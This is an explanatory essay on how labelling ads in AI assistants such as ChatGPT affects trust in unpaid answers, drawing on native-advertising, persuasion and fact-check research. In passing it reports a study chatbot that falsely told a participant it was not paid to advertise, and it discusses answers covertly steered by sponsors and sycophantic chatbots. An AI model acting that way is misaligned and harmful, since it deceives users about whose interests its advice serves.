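# How labelling sponsored content affects trust in an AI assistant's other answers

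## The question and the comparisons that answer it

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions in conversation, and several of the largest now carry advertising. OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and had extended them to 89 countries by October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Google sells ads in AI Mode, the conversational form of its search engine. Both companies label the paid material as sponsored. The label is meant to inform the user about one item, but it may also change how much the user trusts everything around it, including answers nobody paid for.

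A runner asks ChatGPT which running shoes to buy. The answer compares several models, and below it is a separate ad from a shoe company, labelled as sponsored. A few minutes later, the runner mentions that one knee hurts on downhill runs. ChatGPT suggests shorter strides, a week of rest and checking whether the old shoes have worn out. No ad appears with this answer because OpenAI keeps ads out of conversations about personal health, according to its *Ads in ChatGPT*. New shoes may well help the knee, but they are also what the earlier advertiser sells. Does the label on that ad change how much the runner believes the advice about the knee, and should it?

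### Terms

Sponsored content is any part of an answer, page or list that was included or changed because someone paid. Changes matter with AI because a sentence might have been in the answer anyway, with the payment only making it more enthusiastic. Everything else the same source says is unpaid content, which marketers call organic. A label, or disclosure, is a notice that a given item is sponsored.

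Native advertising is advertising made to look like the unpaid content around it. *The Effects of Disclosure Format on Native Advertising Recognition and Audience Perceptions* describes how it appears on news sites as news stories, features and columns. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, gives an example close to the runner's case in its guide for businesses. A shoe company places an article called "Running Gear Up: Mistakes to Avoid" on a fitness site. The article mixes training tips with a recommendation of the company's own shoes for preventing injury. Readers would probably take this for a journalist's independent view, so the FTC says it needs a clear label, because knowing that something is an ad affects whether people engage with it and how much weight they give it.

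On that reasoning, a label that makes readers more sceptical of the ad works as intended. Sponsored content or its label can also change readers' trust in unpaid content, such as the articles on either side of the ad. This separate effect is called spillover, and it can be negative or positive.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) traces trust to beliefs about another party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Perceived integrity is the belief that a source is honest and keeps to acceptable principles. The runner may think ChatGPT knows as much about knees as it did ten minutes ago and still wonder whose interests the advice serves. A survey question about accuracy could miss that doubt.

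### Where the paid material sits

The shoe ad is a separate unit beside the answer, so a user who looks can see where the ad stops. OpenAI runs its ads on different systems from the chat model, and by default ChatGPT has no access to the ads. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) reviewed the companies' public documentation as of May 2026 and found that Microsoft's Copilot does much the same, but adds a short "ad voice" passage explaining how the ad relates to the conversation.

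A paid item can also appear inside the answer. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) announced a test of one such format, the "Highlighted Answer". When AI Mode lists language apps for a trip, for example, an app whose maker has paid can appear on the list with a "Sponsored" tag. MediaPost's *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* (2026) reported a paid listing in the middle of a generated response. The FTC's guide gives an older example in which a resort pays to add a twenty-first photograph to an unpaid article on the twenty most beautiful places to vacation. The unpaid content here is the other entries on the same list, and a reader who notices the tag has an obvious reason to wonder how those entries were chosen.

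The third possibility is paid steering, where a sponsor pays to influence the wording or selection of the answer itself. Felix Simon, a researcher at the Reuters Institute in Oxford, gives the example of a user who asks for the best coffee brand and sees Lavazza at the top because Lavazza paid. In *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots*, he considers this outcome less likely than the others, partly because many countries already prohibit hidden advertising. Qiu and Mei knew of no production system with a publicly documented auction for places in generated text. However, researchers can easily instruct a model to favour a sponsor, and have done so in experiments.

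A sponsor can steer an answer without naming a product. Qiu and Mei distinguish mentioning a product from framing a whole category favourably, redirecting what the user does next, and shaping preferences over the long run. In the runner's case, a shoe company might pay to have footwear-related explanations of knee pain come first. There would be no single item to label. An honest notice would have to cover the whole answer, so the runner would have no clearly unpaid part to rely on.

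Some formats don't fit neatly into these placements. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, in which a user clicks an ad and begins a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors. The conversation starts from a separate ad unit, but everything the agent writes is sponsored content in the same conversational form as the assistant's unpaid answers. Google puts what it calls an "independent AI explainer" inside its new ads. Google's model, Gemini, writes the explainer, but the text appears because an advertiser paid for the ad, so it counts as sponsored content even if it is fair.

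### Four conditions, two comparisons

Studies of labelling compare people in some of the following situations, and rarely in all of them.

| Condition | What the assistant shows | What the user believes |
|---|---|---|
| No ads | Unpaid content only | Nobody paid for this, which is correct |
| Hidden ads nobody notices | Paid material without a label | Nobody paid for this, which is wrong |
| Hidden ads that are found out | Paid material without a label | Someone paid and the assistant kept quiet about it |
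| Labelled ads | Paid material with a label | Someone paid for the marked part, if the user saw the mark |

The label effect is the difference in trust between a labelled ad and the same ad without a label. The ad effect is the difference in trust between a service with labelled ads and the same service with no ads. Research reports in this field often fail to separate the two effects, although one can be positive while the other is negative.

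A little notation shows how. Write N for average trust in the unpaid content when there are no ads, H for trust when ads are hidden and unnoticed, F for trust among people who find hidden ads out, and L for trust when ads carry labels. If a share p of users find the hidden ads, then:

- Label effect = L − [(1 − p) × H + p × F]
- Ad effect = L − N

In an invented example on a seven-point scale, average trust is 5.0 without ads (N), 5.4 with hidden ads that users haven't noticed (H), 3.5 among users who have discovered the hidden ads (F), and 5.2 with labelled ads (L). If nobody finds the hidden ads, the label effect is −0.2, so labels reduce trust. The ad effect is +0.2, because the labelled service is trusted slightly more than the one without ads. If one user in five finds the hidden ads, average trust in the unlabelled service drops to 5.02 and the label effect becomes +0.18. A short experiment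 in which hardly anyone spots the hidden ads will therefore tend to make labels look worse than they would over months of real use, provided that people eventually find out and mind when they do.

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found something like an H higher than N. It compared a chatbot without ads, one that worked product ads into its replies, and one that did the same with a "Sponsored" link in the corner. With the GPT-4o model, people rated the version with unlabelled ads highest for credibility and helpfulness, and the labelled version still scored above the one with no ads. The label effect was therefore negative and the ad effect positive. Some participants mistook the advertised products for references. With only about thirty people in each group, the result is more useful for illustrating the arithmetic than for estimating either effect. The ratings also covered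 the whole chatbot, including its ads.

Other experiments have no ad-free comparison group. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book with help from a chatbot that promoted randomly selected titles. Participants picked a promoted title 61.2% of the time without a label and 55.5% of the time with labels and an advance warning, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This comparison measures the combined effect of the labels and the warning. Because every chatbot in the study promoted some titles, the experiment cannot show how adding labelled promotion affects a service that had no promotion.

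*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same answer and ad throughout and tested the ad in four positions, from before the answer to after it. Readers preferred the ad closer to the end when it was labelled than when it wasn't. Readers never saw the answer without an ad, so the experiment can help a company decide where to put a labelled ad, but not whether to include one.

Leaving unlabelled ads out of a study is just as serious. If the study finds less trust with labelled ads than with no ads, readers can't tell whether the label or the advertising is responsible. A company might conclude that it should make its labels fainter when users objected to the ads themselves. A regulator deciding whether to require labels needs to know how the label affects trust. A company deciding whether to sell ads, or a user deciding whether an ad-free subscription is worth the money, needs to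 know how the ads affect it.

People can find out about undisclosed sponsorship in various ways, but experimenters have mostly used an artificial one, which is to tell participants at the end. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and gave participants a second chance to swap their chosen book for a dollar, the share who kept it fell by about five percentage points in the groups where the chatbot had pushed titles. The fall was just as large among those who had seen labels all along. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, one participant found out after asking the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise and being told it wasn't. Learning of a hidden ad from a researcher is probably a milder experience than that.

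### When a fall in trust is a loss

If a good study found that the labelled shoe ad made people believe the knee advice less, that effect could be harmful or helpful, depending on the advice. Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable and independent the content is. A runner who discounts sound advice that no sponsor influenced loses something, perhaps a month of training. But if sponsors do influence what the assistant says about knees, the runner trusted it too much before and is right to doubt it now.

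Qiu and Mei offer a way to state independence precisely. They define commercial influence as the probability that a model recommends product *x* to user *u* in context *c* when a sponsor intervenes, minus the same probability when no one does:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here π is the intervention, ∅ is the absence of one, and "do" means that someone sets the condition deliberately instead of just observing it. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises "answer independence", meaning that ads do not change the unpaid answer. If that promise holds, the difference should be zero for everything ChatGPT writes above the ad, though the answer could still be wrong for reasons unrelated to advertising.

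*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sets a stricter standard, under which trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. If the system became better or worse at what people rely on it to do, their trust would have to change too. A runner who believes everything ChatGPT writes may be right about the knee, but would have been equally confident in an answer that an advertiser had paid to influence. For this reason, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) separates warranted trust from appropriate trust, which can match the system's trustworthiness by luck.

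The same standard applies to doubt, and labels alone make it hard to meet. An assistant that keeps its answers independent of sponsors and one that quietly tilts them in sponsors' favor could show the same ad with the same "Sponsored" tag. If users react to the tag alone, they will lose equal amounts of trust in both, though the loss is justified only for the second, and they can't tell from the screen which one they are using. An experiment on users can measure how much trust changes, but judging whether it should have changed requires evidence about the models.

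### What studies measure

Researchers mainly measure how much people say they trust the source, what they choose or come to believe, and whether they keep using the service. These outcomes don't always change together. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot that tended to take their side. Labels warning of this tendency lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16 to 0.18 of a standard deviation and people's stated likelihood of returning by 0.11 to 0.15, but barely changed the chatbot's influence on them. This suggests that trust ratings may be an unreliable guide to people's choices, though these were not advertising labels.

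By contrast, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them on a policy issue reduced its persuasiveness. This may be because most people took in the notice, which 79.1% of those who received it recalled correctly. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, about half of the people shown a "Sponsored" link never noticed it. A reasoned response to a label requires recognition, meaning the user's awareness that a given item is an advertisement. Recognition is also hard to measure. In the policy experiment, 29.5% of people who saw no label reported seeing one that said they were talking to an AI.

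Even if everyone recognised the sponsored content, the outcomes could differ. A trust rating is about the source, while a choice also depends on the product, so a person can trust a chatbot less and still want the book it recommended. Continued use depends on the alternatives. A ChatGPT user on the free plan can avoid ads by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer messages, and someone who dislikes ads but does neither may be staying because of the price. A questionnaire rating of "likelihood of returning" is even weaker evidence, because it doesn't commit the person to returning.

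Most of these measures also capture something other than spillover. The e-book experiment recorded whether people chose the sponsored titles. Ai and colleagues came closer by asking readers which version better preserved the usefulness of the non-ad content, but that doesn't show whether readers believed it. The direct test would use the knee question. Researchers would show people a labelled ad, an unlabelled ad or no ad, then have the assistant answer a question about something no advertiser paid for, and measure how far people believe the answer and whether they act on it.

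## Why a label could lower or raise trust in unlabelled content

A runner who sees a shoe ad labelled "Sponsored" in ChatGPT can infer that the company behind it takes money from businesses that sell running shoes, which is still true when the runner later asks about a knee. Theories that predict a fall in trust mostly start from this inference, while theories that predict a rise start from the fact that the company labelled the ad, which suggests that unlabelled content is not paid for. Researchers developed nearly all of these theories for salespeople, online shops, news sites and fact-checks, so each needs an extra step before it applies to an assistant.

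### From recognising an ad to doubting the answer

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that research on persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about it. They called shoppers' ideas about what advertisers want and how they try to get it "persuasion knowledge". In their model, people combine this knowledge with what they know about the topic and the persuader to judge both the product and the marketer.

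The "change of meaning" is the part of the model that matters most for labels. It happens when someone comes to see a remark or a design choice as a persuasion tactic. For example, a reader might first take "excellent cushioning on descents" as information about a shoe. Once they see it as a phrase somebody chose to sell shoes, they have a reason to discount it, look for what it omits, or stop reading.

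The label will lower the runner's trust in the knee advice only if the runner notices it, sees the ad as an attempt to sell something, and holds ChatGPT partly responsible for it. The last step is the most doubtful. A newspaper reader can resent an advertiser without distrusting the football reporter, and the runner may likewise blame only the shoe company, especially if its ad sits in a separate box. It is much harder to separate the advertiser from the assistant if the paid item is one entry in a list that the assistant wrote.

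People can also be suspicious when the motive they suspect is absent. *Suspicious minds* (Ray, 2007) describes a study by marketing researcher Peter Darke and two colleagues in which 102 people bought sunglasses at a kiosk. Some clerks flattered customers before the purchase, some flattered them afterwards, and others just chatted. The customers then rated how trustworthy the clerk was. A compliment after the sale can't help to close it, but Darke concluded that people assume the worst even when flattery has no obvious motive. A runner who doubts the assistant's knee advice because of an earlier ad may be making the same kind of mistake.

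But persuasion knowledge doesn't always produce distrust. Kellogg Insight (2017) reports research by Kent Grayson and a colleague in which customers found some marketing tactics manipulative and others, such as citing third-party rankings, legitimate and informative. Someone who knows how free services make money could see a clearly marked ad as legitimate too. In experiments with recommendation software, people's reactions to a label did depend on what they already knew. So the model explains how a label could lower trust in an assistant, but it can't be used to predict whether a label will do so unless we know what the user already believes.

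Friestad and Wright's model also assumes that people can tell when someone is trying to persuade them. With native advertising, they usually can't. According to Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017), experiments have frequently found that fewer than 20% of readers of sponsored articles correctly identified them as advertising. Wojdynski and Evans proposed the Covert Advertising Recognition and Effects (CARE) model, which covers this earlier stage of recognising the advertising.

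According to *Native Advertising in a Mobile Era* (Amazeen, 2021), people can recognise an ad "top-down", by reading a disclosure, or "bottom-up", by noticing features of the message and its surroundings. Either way, recognition activates an advertising schema, a mental category built from past experience, and the reader begins to treat the message as persuasion. This depends partly on the reader's ability and motivation to process the page. Two people who both recognise an ad can still react differently, because their reactions depend on how they see its information and presentation.

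In two experiments with US adults, Amazeen tested how ability and motivation affect whether readers recognise native advertising. She told some participants to read an article carefully because questions about its topic, author and source would follow, and told others to read only for as long as it interested them. In one of the experiments, she also randomly assigned people to a phone or a desktop computer. The more motivated readers were more likely to recognise native advertising, but their motivation didn't make up for the extra effort of reading on a phone. A label that works on a computer may therefore do little on a phone, even for the same user.

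CARE concerns real ads, but it also implies that people can mistake unpaid answers for ads through the bottom-up route. Once the runner has learned from labels that ChatGPT carries shoe ads, they may take a sentence about worn-out shoes in the knee advice for another ad. They would then doubt that answer because of its wording, without trusting the assistant less in general.

### Broken promises and distrust that travels

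Persuasion knowledge leads to a fairly unemotional inference about motives, but people can also feel wronged. *When employees feel betrayed* (Morrison and Robinson, 1997) defines an employee's psychological contract as their beliefs about what they and the organisation owe each other, whether or not anything was signed. It uses "violation" to mean the anger and sense of betrayal that often follow when the employee believes the organisation hasn't kept its side.

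*Psychological Contract Violation in Online Marketplaces* applies the idea to shopping, using data from 404 buyers in eBay's and Amazon's online auctions. The violations included fraud, misrepresented products and late delivery. Buyers who felt that one seller had violated the contract tended to feel the same way about the marketplace's whole community of sellers. Those who generalised in this way had lower trust, and trust also mattered less to whether they intended to buy, as if they were now considering what could go wrong rather than whom to trust. Buyers with good past experience were less likely to generalise. These are associations among real buyers, who may have differed in other ways, so they are weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would be.

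A label could lower trust in an assistant if users feel it breaks an implied promise. Someone who used ChatGPT for years before it carried ads may have assumed that it worked only for them. When they learn from the label that it doesn't, they may blame the company for taking the money, even though it was open about doing so. *Effects of sponsorship disclosures on social media influencer–user psychological contract violation* (Jhawar, Varshney and Kumar, 2024) reports four online experiments in which disclosing sponsorship made people more inclined to avoid a social media influencer or switch to another. A feeling that the influencer had broken an implied contract helped to explain the reaction, and a statement declaring the influencer's honesty softened it. The effect could be smaller for an assistant, because people may expect more personal loyalty from an influencer than from software.

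A user who finds hidden ads objects to both the sponsorship and the failure to disclose it. The closest evidence on this comes from research on deceptive advertising. In "The Defensive Consumer", Darke and Robin Ritchie found that a deceptive ad made people respond worse to later ads, both from the same source and from others. Ray reports that the effect persisted for ads people saw 24 hours later. Darke's explanation is that deception gives people negative beliefs about advertising and marketing in general, which they then apply to the next ad they see.

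Disappointment without deception may be enough to make distrust spread. *Great expectations and broken promises* (Darke, Ashworth and Main, 2010) identifies distrust as a by-product when a product turns out worse than people expected. Distrust can also spread less even when people still resent the original deception. *How social exclusion prevents carryover effects of deception* (Aghakhani, 2014) reports one online and three laboratory experiments in which people who felt socially excluded carried less of their distrust over to unrelated ads but disliked the deceptive ad as much as before.

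Darke and Ritchie's result does not apply directly to labelled ads in an assistant. They studied deception, and a clear label removes at least one kind of deception. They also measured responses to more advertising, and the knee advice isn't an ad. But the distrust in their experiments spread to companies that had done nothing wrong, and an assistant's next answer is arguably more closely tied to its hidden ad than those companies were to the original deception. Their work therefore gives a good reason to expect that users who discover unlabelled ads will trust the assistant's other answers less, but only a weak reason to expect the same effect from labels.

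### Credit for candour

Labelling an ad can make it less persuasive, so users may take a company's choice to label it as a sign of honesty. *Consumer Responses to Covert Marketing Communications* (Ju, Lee and Sherrick, 2022) tested part of this idea with 600 US adults, who saw native advertising on news pages. Some ads were labelled "advertisement" and others "brand voice", a vaguer term. The "advertisement" label made the sponsorship seem more transparent, and people who saw it as transparent evaluated the advertising more favourably. Without that impression of transparency, the label's indirect effect was negative. The benefit was greater when the label was more prominent.

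An advertiser who prefers faint labels would expect the opposite. However, the advertisers gained the credit in the experiment, and Ju and colleagues measured responses to the ads, not to the news articles around them. For an assistant's other answers to benefit, users would have to credit the company that runs the assistant. That is plausible, since the company designs the label and decides how visible to make it, but less so if users know that the law requires labels, because then a label only shows that the company obeys the law.

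### The implied truth effect

Trust in unlabelled items can rise even if nobody credits the company with honesty. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on false news headlines made headlines without a warning more believable, including false ones. Readers can't tell whether fact-checkers approved a headline without a warning or never checked it, and the possibility of approval makes the headline more believable.

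Suppose that 50 of 100 headlines are true, and that fact-checkers examine half of the true ones and half of the false ones without making mistakes. If they put warnings on the 25 false headlines they find, 75 headlines remain unmarked. Of those, 50 are true, so an unmarked headline now has a 67% chance of being true instead of 50%. If the fact-checkers also mark the 25 headlines they verified as true, 50 unmarked headlines remain, 25 of them true, and the chance returns to 50%. Pennycook and colleagues showed with a formal model that warnings alone should raise belief in unmarked headlines, whatever the reader believed beforehand, and that also marking verified headlines should cancel the effect.

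Their first experiment recruited 5,271 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 fabricated headlines, formatted as Facebook posts. The control group saw no warnings. For the other group, six of the fabricated headlines carried the notice "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 US election. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of fabricated headlines that carried it from 0.220 to 0.187. It raised the average rating of fabricated headlines without a warning from 0.220 to 0.229, and that of true headlines from 0.530 to 0.542. These increases were about a third the size of the decrease, and all the effects were small, perhaps because many people overlooked the notice or didn't understand it.

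In the second experiment, 1,568 people who were willing to share political content on social media said whether they would share each of 32 headlines, half of them true. The warning was now the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. One group saw no stamps, another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third group saw those stamps as well as "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true headlines.

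| Share of headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines with a "FALSE" stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headlines without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headlines without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the implied truth effect, as the model had predicted, and even reversed it. People who saw both stamps were less willing to share unstamped headlines than the control group was. The "TRUE" stamps also reduced the share of participants who thought that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, from 38.3% with "FALSE" stamps alone to 16.0% with both.

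Participants in the second experiment had good reason to trust unstamped headlines. Pennycook and colleagues had told them that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, and when only "FALSE" stamps were used, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true. Fact-checkers examine a much smaller share of stories on social media, which should weaken the inference that an unstamped story is true but extend it to many more false stories. In this experiment, a stamp cut the sharing of a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, and the lack of one raised it by 6.4 points. At those rates, stamping fewer than about a third of false headlines would increase the sharing of false headlines overall.

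If a company labels its assistant's ad boxes but also lets sponsors influence some of the text, users who assume that all sponsored content is labelled would trust the influenced text more than if there were no labels. *Winning the Battle but Losing the War* (2021) reports a similar effect within advertising. People trained to spot illegitimate endorsers were more vulnerable to a restrictive footnote in the same ad than people with no training, apparently because they stopped looking for other tricks once they had found the one they were trained to spot.

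Headlines that carried warnings came from many publishers, so a warning on one gave readers no reason to distrust the writer of the next. An assistant, however, writes all of its own answers. A user who sees an ad label learns that unmarked answers may have been screened in some way, but also that the assistant has sponsors. These push trust in opposite directions, so Pennycook and colleagues' model no longer guarantees that trust in unmarked content will rise.

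### One label, two users

A small calculation with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how the same label can lower one person's trust and raise another's. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that the company behind an assistant is one of three kinds:

- It has no sponsors.
- It has sponsors and labels everything they pay for.
- It has sponsors and hides some of what they pay for, so that 30% of its unlabelled recommendations are paid.

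A naive user assigns a probability of 0.6 to the assistant having no sponsors, 0.2 to the company being open about all its sponsors, and 0.2 to the company hiding sponsorship. An informed user knows that the assistant has sponsors but not whether the company is open about all of them, and so starts with 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Only a company that hides sponsorship produces unlabelled paid recommendations, and 30% of its unlabelled recommendations are paid. The chance that any given unlabelled recommendation is paid is therefore 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, for the naive user and 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%, for the informed user.

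Suppose the user now sees a label. The chance of seeing one in any session is 0 if the company has no sponsors, 0.5 if it labels everything and 0.2 if it hides some. Multiplying the naive user's starting probabilities by these chances gives 0, 0.10 and 0.04, which add up to 0.14. The probability that the company hides sponsorship is now 0.04 ÷ 0.14, or about 0.29, and multiplying that by 0.3 gives a chance of about 8.6% that an unlabelled recommendation is paid. For the informed user, the products are 0, 0.25 and 0.10, which add up to 0.35, so the probability that the company hides sponsorship is 0.10 ÷ 0.35, also about 0.29.

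| Perceived chance that an unlabelled recommendation is paid | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| Before the session | 6% | 15% |
| After a session with a label | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| After a session without a label | 5.6% | 18.5% |

The label rules out a company without sponsors, which lowers the naive user's trust but doesn't affect the informed user, who had already ruled that out. It also reassures both users, because an open company labels more often than a secretive one and is therefore the more likely source of a label. They end up at the same figure because both began by thinking the open and the secretive company equally likely. In general, a label makes a user more suspicious if the user thought a label less likely than it would be from a secretive company. A secretive company would show a label with probability 0.2, while the naive user had expected one with probability 0.14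 and the informed user with probability 0.35.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that secretive companies label less than open ones. If they also showed labels in half of all sessions, the naive user's figure would rise from 6% to 15% and the informed user's would stay at 15%. A secretive company has an obvious incentive to do this, since it loses little by showing a few conspicuous labels and they make it look open.

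An experiment that averaged over both kinds of user could miss these effects. In a sample with five naive users for every two informed ones, the increases and decreases in suspicion would cancel exactly. The researchers would report that labels have no effect on trust in unpaid content, even though every participant's trust had changed.

The direction of the change also doesn't show whether a user's estimate has become more accurate. If the company labels all its sponsored content, the correct figure is 0%, so the label has moved the informed user closer to the truth and the naive user further away. If the company hides some sponsorship, the correct figure is 30% and the reverse is true.

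### Inattention, emotion and repeated use

The calculation assumes that users notice every label. An informed user who expects labels but misses the one on the screen, and concludes that there wasn't one, moves from 15% to 18.5%. Faint labels could therefore reduce trust in an honest company among users who would have given it credit for labelling if they had noticed.

It also leaves out feelings. The naive user's suspicion rises by less than three percentage points, which hardly seems a reason to leave a service. But a user who feels betrayed could react much more strongly to the same information, and could also begin to doubt the assistant on matters unrelated to the label, such as its ability to do algebra.

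Over repeated use, the naive user's initial loss of trust might reverse. Suppose the company labels all paid recommendations, and five of ten sessions contain a label. If the user keeps applying the same rule, the perceived chance that an unlabelled recommendation is paid falls from 6% to about 2.9%. If the company is secretive and two of ten sessions contain a label, that chance rises to about 26%. A one-session study would measure the naive user's initial doubt but miss that longer use of an honest assistant would remove it.

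Real users are unlikely to keep track of sources this well. Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005), in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, found that repeatedly telling older adults that a consumer claim was false helped them remember this in the short term, but made them more likely to remember the claim as true three days later. The repetition had made the claim familiar, and they had forgotten the context in which they met it. Similarly, a week after seeing a labelled ad in ChatGPT, the runner may remember that the shoe came up there but forget that it was in an ad. Advertisers would then benefit from the assistant's reputation despite the label.

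### What each theory predicts

A fall in average trust would fit several of these theories, and so would a rise. They differ more in their predictions about who will react, to which answers, and under what conditions.

| Mechanism | Expected change in trust in unpaid content | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion knowledge | A fall if users see the assistant as a party to the selling, largest for answers close to what sponsors sell | An equal fall for answers on subjects with nothing to sell |
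| Covert advertising recognition | Changes mainly among people who recognise the ad | The same reaction to a label from people who recognised the ad and people who didn't |
| Contract violation | A fall in perceived integrity, with anger and a wish to leave, among people who expected no sponsors | An equal fall among people who expected ads all along |
| Carried-over distrust | A lasting fall after people discover hidden ads | Clear labels doing as much damage as discovered deception |
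| Credit for candour | A rise in perceived integrity when labels are plain and prominent | Plainer labels making the company seem less honest |
| Implied truth | A rise for anything unlabelled, including hidden ads | The same rise when users know that many paid items have no label |
| Bayesian updating | A fall among naive users and a rise among informed ones | Both groups moving in the same direction when labels clearly distinguish open companies from secretive ones |

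Two of these mechanisms could both raise trust, and a variation on the "TRUE" stamps would help to separate them. Researchers could add the words "No sponsor influenced this answer" to some of an assistant's unpaid answers and leave others unmarked. If users had trusted unmarked answers because they took the missing label as a sign of approval, that trust should drop once other answers carry an explicit guarantee. If users had instead come to see the company as honest, most of that trust should remain.

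## Experiments with native advertising on news sites

News readers who see native advertising are in much the same position as the runner using ChatGPT. Most experiments measure what readers think of a publisher that carries these ads. A few measure trust in ordinary news near the ad, which is the closest news research comes to the knee question.

### How many readers notice

Wojdynski and Evans tested the position and wording of labels in 2016. *The Effects of Disclosure Format on Native Advertising Recognition and Audience Perceptions* reports that labels above the headline in their study were less effective than labels placed just after the article began or well into it. People were also more likely to recognise the ad if the label included the word "advertising" or "sponsored".

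Amazeen and Wojdynski then tested how far a better label could raise the low rates at which readers in such experiments recognise native ads. In early 2017 they had a representative sample of 800 US adults read a real native ad for Bank of America, an article about online banking. It appeared on a page from Vox, the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal. They varied the label's wording, size and colour, and whether the bank's logo stood next to it.

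| Feature of the label | Version | Readers who recognised the ad |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Partner content" | 3.4% |
| | "Sponsored content" | 9.8% |
| | "Paid advertisement from" the bank | 12.0% |
| Appearance | Small, pale grey text | 5.5% |
| | Large text on a red box | 11.0% |
| Logo | Absent | 6.6% |
| | Present | 10.5% |

Overall, 9% of people recognised the ad. Among those who saw the clearest wording, 12% did, more than three times the share among those who saw the vaguest. The difference the logo made could be due to chance.

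These figures are low partly because the test was demanding. Participants had to say that the page contained advertising and then explain in their own words that the article, or the whole page, was an ad. Amazeen and Wojdynski acknowledge that some people may have thought the question was only about display ads. An easier question gives a different impression. In *Native Advertising and Endorsement*, Hoofnagle and Meleshinsky showed nearly 600 people an advertorial, an ad written like an article, on a blog. Only 27% thought a reporter or editor had written it.

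Some readers also report advertising that isn't there. In *Saving media or trading on trust?*, Amazeen and Muddiman (2017) found that 34% of people who read a labelled ad said there was advertising on the page, as did 21% of those who read a version with no brand and a reporter's byline. Some described banner ads that didn't exist. This fits the prediction that people who know a site carries disguised ads will sometimes mistake unpaid content for advertising, though the participants may have been guessing.

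Publishers have commercial reasons not to use the most effective labels. According to figures cited in *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026), native ads get 53% more views than traditional ads and have two to three times the click-through rate. Some of that advantage presumably comes from readers who take them for news. The wording on real sites ranges from "sponsored by" to "in association with" and "brought to you by". Amazeen and Wojdynski cite evidence that publishers made labels less prominent after advertisers complained that readers could recognise them too easily. They concede that advertisers would object for the same reason to many of the labels they tested.

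### What readers who notice think of the publisher

On a seven-point scale, people who recognised the banking article as an ad rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 on average, compared with 4.46 among those who didn't. A separate group, who read the same article under a reporter's byline with an ordinary display ad in the middle, rated it at 4.39. The disguised ad therefore didn't lower the publisher's credibility among readers who failed to recognise it, at least within a single sitting.

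The people who recognised the ad also felt warmer towards journalism as a whole. They rated it 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 51 among people who didn't recognise the ad and 49 among those who saw the display ad. Amazeen and Wojdynski's conference poster, *The Effects of Native Advertising Disclosure Format on Audience Perceptions*, reports the same pattern for media institutions and federal regulators. It describes the same 800 people, so it doesn't confirm the finding independently.

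Readers can trust a publisher less and feel warmer towards journalism at the same time. A reader may think that the New York Times shouldn't have run the bank's article, and value real reporting more as a result. Amazeen and Wojdynski suggest that people who can spot fake journalism appreciate genuine journalism more. Similarly, a user who notices an ad in ChatGPT might trust ChatGPT less but care more about independent advice, and look for it elsewhere. Another possible explanation for the experiment's result is that the people who recognised the ad liked journalism more before it began.

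Amazeen and Muddiman tested whether an established name protects a publisher. They recruited 443 people through Mechanical Turk in March 2016 and showed most of them an article about turning ice cream into energy. Some read it as a Ben & Jerry's ad labelled "Sponsored Content", others as a news story that didn't mention the brand. The article appeared either in a well-known newspaper or on UpdateNews.com, a site the researchers had invented.

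The label alone made no difference to how people rated the article. People who recognised the ad had much worse attitudes towards the invented site than those who had read the news version. The drop for the newspapers was small enough to be due to chance. The invented site's credibility fell very sharply, from 4.93 to 3.53, among people who specifically mentioned the label, but only 19 people in the whole experiment did so, and some of them had seen it in a newspaper.

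The evidence also does not establish that online publishers are more vulnerable than newspapers. UpdateNews.com was unknown as well as online, so readers had no earlier experience of it to weigh against the ad. When Amazeen and Wojdynski used Vox, a real online publisher, they found no reliable difference between it and the newspapers. But only 27% of the people who read the article on Vox remembered where they had read it, so any difference would have been hard to detect.

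Readers seem to hold the publisher responsible for these ads, sometimes more than the advertiser. McVerry (2016) describes a Penn State study by Wu and colleagues in which people who saw content identified as native advertising thought less of the news outlet, but no less of the company being promoted. Wojdynski and Evans found that people thought less of the advertiser too. Readers may blame the publisher because it let the ad look like one of its own articles.

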